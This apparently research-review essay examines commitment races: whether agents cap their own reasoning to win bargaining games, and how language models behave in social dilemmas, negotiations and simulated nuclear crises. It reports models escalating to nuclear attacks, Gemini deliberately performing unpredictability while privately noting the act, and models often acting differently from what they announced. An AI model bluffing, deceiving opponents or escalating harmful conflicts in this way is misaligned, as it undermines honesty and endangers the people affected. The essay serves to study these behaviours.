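A hidden copy or an outside helper can affect the game only if its answer reaches the car, so Bob doesn't have to inspect every computer Ann could use. If he knows that nothing can reach the car after a certain moment, and that the program inside is too simple to react to him, he can safely ignore what Ann's other copies compute. But then he is relying on the car being unable to change course, and Ann has in effect thrown out her steering wheel. A computation cap adds something to an ordinary commitment only if Bob can check part of what Ann has computed but can't tell directly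 what she will do, as with the log of traced programs described earlier.

### Whether capable agents would do it

Yudkowsky thinks that capable agents wouldn't reward a cap, so they would have no reason to adopt one. He is as suspicious of arguments for commitment races as he was of the argument that two perfectly rational minds must defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, especially when such an argument concludes that the weaker reasoner wins. In the calculation above, he expects v to be close to zero among capable agents, even if they all notice the cap.

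Kokotajlo agrees that any agent worthy of being called rational will probably handle such cases well, but he is less confident about the agents people will actually build. He says that experts asked today for an account of rationality would offer causal or evidential decision theory, or say to best-respond to your opponent, and that an agent built on any of these would give way to a commitment it had seen. An AI might also pick up such ideas from its surroundings at an early, foolish stage, or learn them because they work well when no opponent is adapting to it. By the time it could change its own rules, it might already be in a commitment race.

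There is a little evidence that training can push a model in this direction. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi favoured causal decision theory more after training on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a twin. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. The researchers want to measure the effect in more realistic settings. A model's answers to questions about decision theory may also differ from its behaviour in a conflict.

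An agent that feared a race might cap its reasoning or change itself in other ways. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that consequentialist agents have strong incentives to make themselves updateless as soon as possible. An updateless agent has less need of a cap, but it may still commit with very little thought. Kokotajlo's worry about early, unwise commitments therefore doesn't depend on agents capping their reasoning.

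He also has reasons for optimism. Realistic agents, whether biological or artificial, don't start out as pure consequentialists unless someone builds them that way, and they will probably have learned some defences against exploitation. If Ann expects most opponents to have such defences, bullying them will mostly waste her resources and get her into fights. He thinks powerful AIs would most likely squabble a bit, create and enforce some norms, and eventually form a stable society. But he still considers the risk unacceptably high.

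Dai is more doubtful. He says humans often give in to threats, and AIs that learn from humans or defer to them may be no better at resisting. Future threats may also be unlike any in human history, and human intuitions could then work even less well. Kokotajlo shares this last concern, though he thinks AIs that learned from humans could in principle surpass them.

#### Leaving the question to later systems

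If later AI systems will be much better at bargaining than people are, it might make sense to let them solve the problem. DiGiovanni accepts part of this. He would leave the choice of a bargaining strategy mostly to smarter AIs, while people make sure that safeguards such as safe Pareto improvements are in place in time. But he thinks people can safely leave less to later systems than others suggest, for several reasons:

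- An AI that is good at solving problems alone, or at getting a group to cooperate, won't necessarily be good at commitment races. The first very capable AIs might do worse than people who have specialised in the subject.
- People may make bad decisions beforehand and lock them into early AIs. His example is training an AI to bargain by a fair policy and adding no other protection.
- How much could go wrong when AIs rationally follow their incentives affects how cautiously people should deploy them, even if the AIs do what their users intend.
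- There may be no single correct decision theory on which AIs would agree, at least not before they have to make important choices. People could at a minimum instruct them to be careful with these problems when they might have to decide without consulting anyone.
- It may take a long time to make cooperative commitments credible, so the work may have to start early. He is unsure how much this matters.

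He also suggests that people might be able to shape an AI's goals and starting beliefs enough to make dangerous commitments less attractive to it, even if they can't fully control its goals.

Greater intelligence doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, imagines two sides who would both benefit from replacing a real fight with a mock one. But if a real fight would be damaging enough, each side would also rather let the other take everything in dispute than fight. Each therefore has a reason to hurry to commit to demanding nearly all of it.

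DiGiovanni's point about early mistakes applies especially to computation caps. A later system can often correct a bad belief by thinking about it. But if an early system has ruled out thinking about a subject and made the rule hard to undo, its successor may never examine whether the rule was wise. This is a good reason to study caps before anyone builds an agent that can impose them, even if one expects the most capable agents to avoid them.

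### Language models that reason more or less

Experiments with language models can show whether more reasoning changes what a model does. Whether a model would choose to reason less in order to influence someone, as Ann does, is a separate question.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) examines how reasoning affects cooperation. In one game, each of four players either keeps some points or contributes them to a project that doubles them and splits the result equally among the four. A player gets back only half of what she contributes, so she earns the most by keeping her points while the others contribute. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly, and in 33% when it first went through 15 reasoning steps.

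They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated:

| Models compared | Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary → reasoning | Group project, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
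| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

When four copies of GPT-4o played the group project for ten rounds, they earned 3,932 points on average, while four copies of o1 earned 740. But in mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, and GPT-4o's contributions fell over time. So reasoning less helped the group but hurt the model that did it, which is the opposite of what Ann hopes for in Chicken.

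The ultimatum game is closer to Ann's situation, because a responder who stubbornly refuses small offers can gain if the proposer knows about it. The smallest share GPT-4o would accept averaged 10% of the money, compared with 6.8% for the reasoning model o1. This difference is small and not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.083). DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern, with the reasoning model demanding 21.9% and the other model 10%. These results don't support a general rule that models demand more when they reason less.

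The models Li and Shirado tested are also old. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. The large differences in the table may therefore have depended on how developers trained the earlier models.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) varied reasoning more directly, by running GPT-5.2 at three levels of effort in 720 simulated supply-chain negotiations:

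| Reasoning effort | Average rounds to finish | Efficiency after counting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 70.7% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 76.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 78.5% |

More effort led to faster deals, although the difference between medium and high effort wasn't statistically significant. Effort didn't change how the bargainers divided the surplus. If low effort had worked as a commitment, low-effort bargainers should have won a larger share when the other side knew about it. But the researchers chose the effort level, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would have chosen a low one.

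*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. More capable models reached more efficient outcomes, but they also took more from weaker ones. Giving a model more reasoning tokens didn't reliably improve its results. So a model usually can't expect to win just because it is weaker, at least in negotiations over several turns, which reward skill in finding and proposing deals much more than Chicken does.

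### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Models also play games that look more like Chicken. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

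The models reasoned about commitment without having the idea explained to them. Claude did so explicitly in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. The opposing model de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks with an observable response, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

That counts against capping one's reasoning as a way to win. If only a quarter of Chicken drivers swerved for a capped driver and the rest went straight, the capped driver would average −7.25. The comparison is loose, though, because Payne's models weren't facing an opponent who visibly couldn't back down. They could reasonably suspect a bluff, since the models did what they announced only about 70% of the time.

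Gemini came closest to deliberately looking irrational. It treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, but won only 4 of its 12 games against other models. It was putting on an act without capping its computation, and wrote in its private reasoning, "I know when I am performing for the cameras". An unpredictable driver also gives Bob less reason to swerve than one who is certain to go straight.

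Deadlines made a large difference. The table shows games against other models:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had no deadline, and opponents learned to exploit this, but it escalated sharply when time was running out. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's pattern of backing down. Just afterwards, GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Someone who must guess from past behaviour whether an opponent will yield, as Ann does when she won't study Bob, could make the same mistake.

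But these deadlines limited the number of turns in the game, not how much a model could think on each turn. They also belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. With only 21 games, a few different results would have changed the win rates considerably.

### Choosing to reason less

None of these models chose to reason less so that an opponent would see it and give way, and no published experiment appears to test whether a model would. Some related studies have found that language models limit how many steps of "he thinks that I think" they work through, and adjust their choices to the opponent they believe they are facing. But a model may stop early because it expects a simple opponent, or because the problem is hard, without trying to influence anyone.

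*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) concerns agents that influence each other without communicating. It is relevant because a model can decline to predict its opponent as a tactic only if it is able to make the prediction, but a model with that ability may not be willing to refrain from using it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) concerns whether models look for information, and it cites research on wilful ignorance in people, but looking for evidence is closer to opening a report than to doing a calculation.

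Researchers could test this directly by having two models play Chicken after each chooses a reasoning budget, which the researchers would enforce. In half the games, the opponent would see the chosen budget before moving. If models chose small budgets more often when the opponent could see them, that would be evidence of the tactic, and the researchers could then check whether opponents swerved more often in response. Poulsen and Roos similarly compared visible and hidden refusals to look. Reasoning would have to carry no penalty, so that a model couldn't choose a small budget just to save effort. The researchers should also run the test with rock-paper-scissors, where showing a small budget shouldn't help, to find out whether models use the tactic only where it works or choose smaller budgets whenever the opponent can see them.
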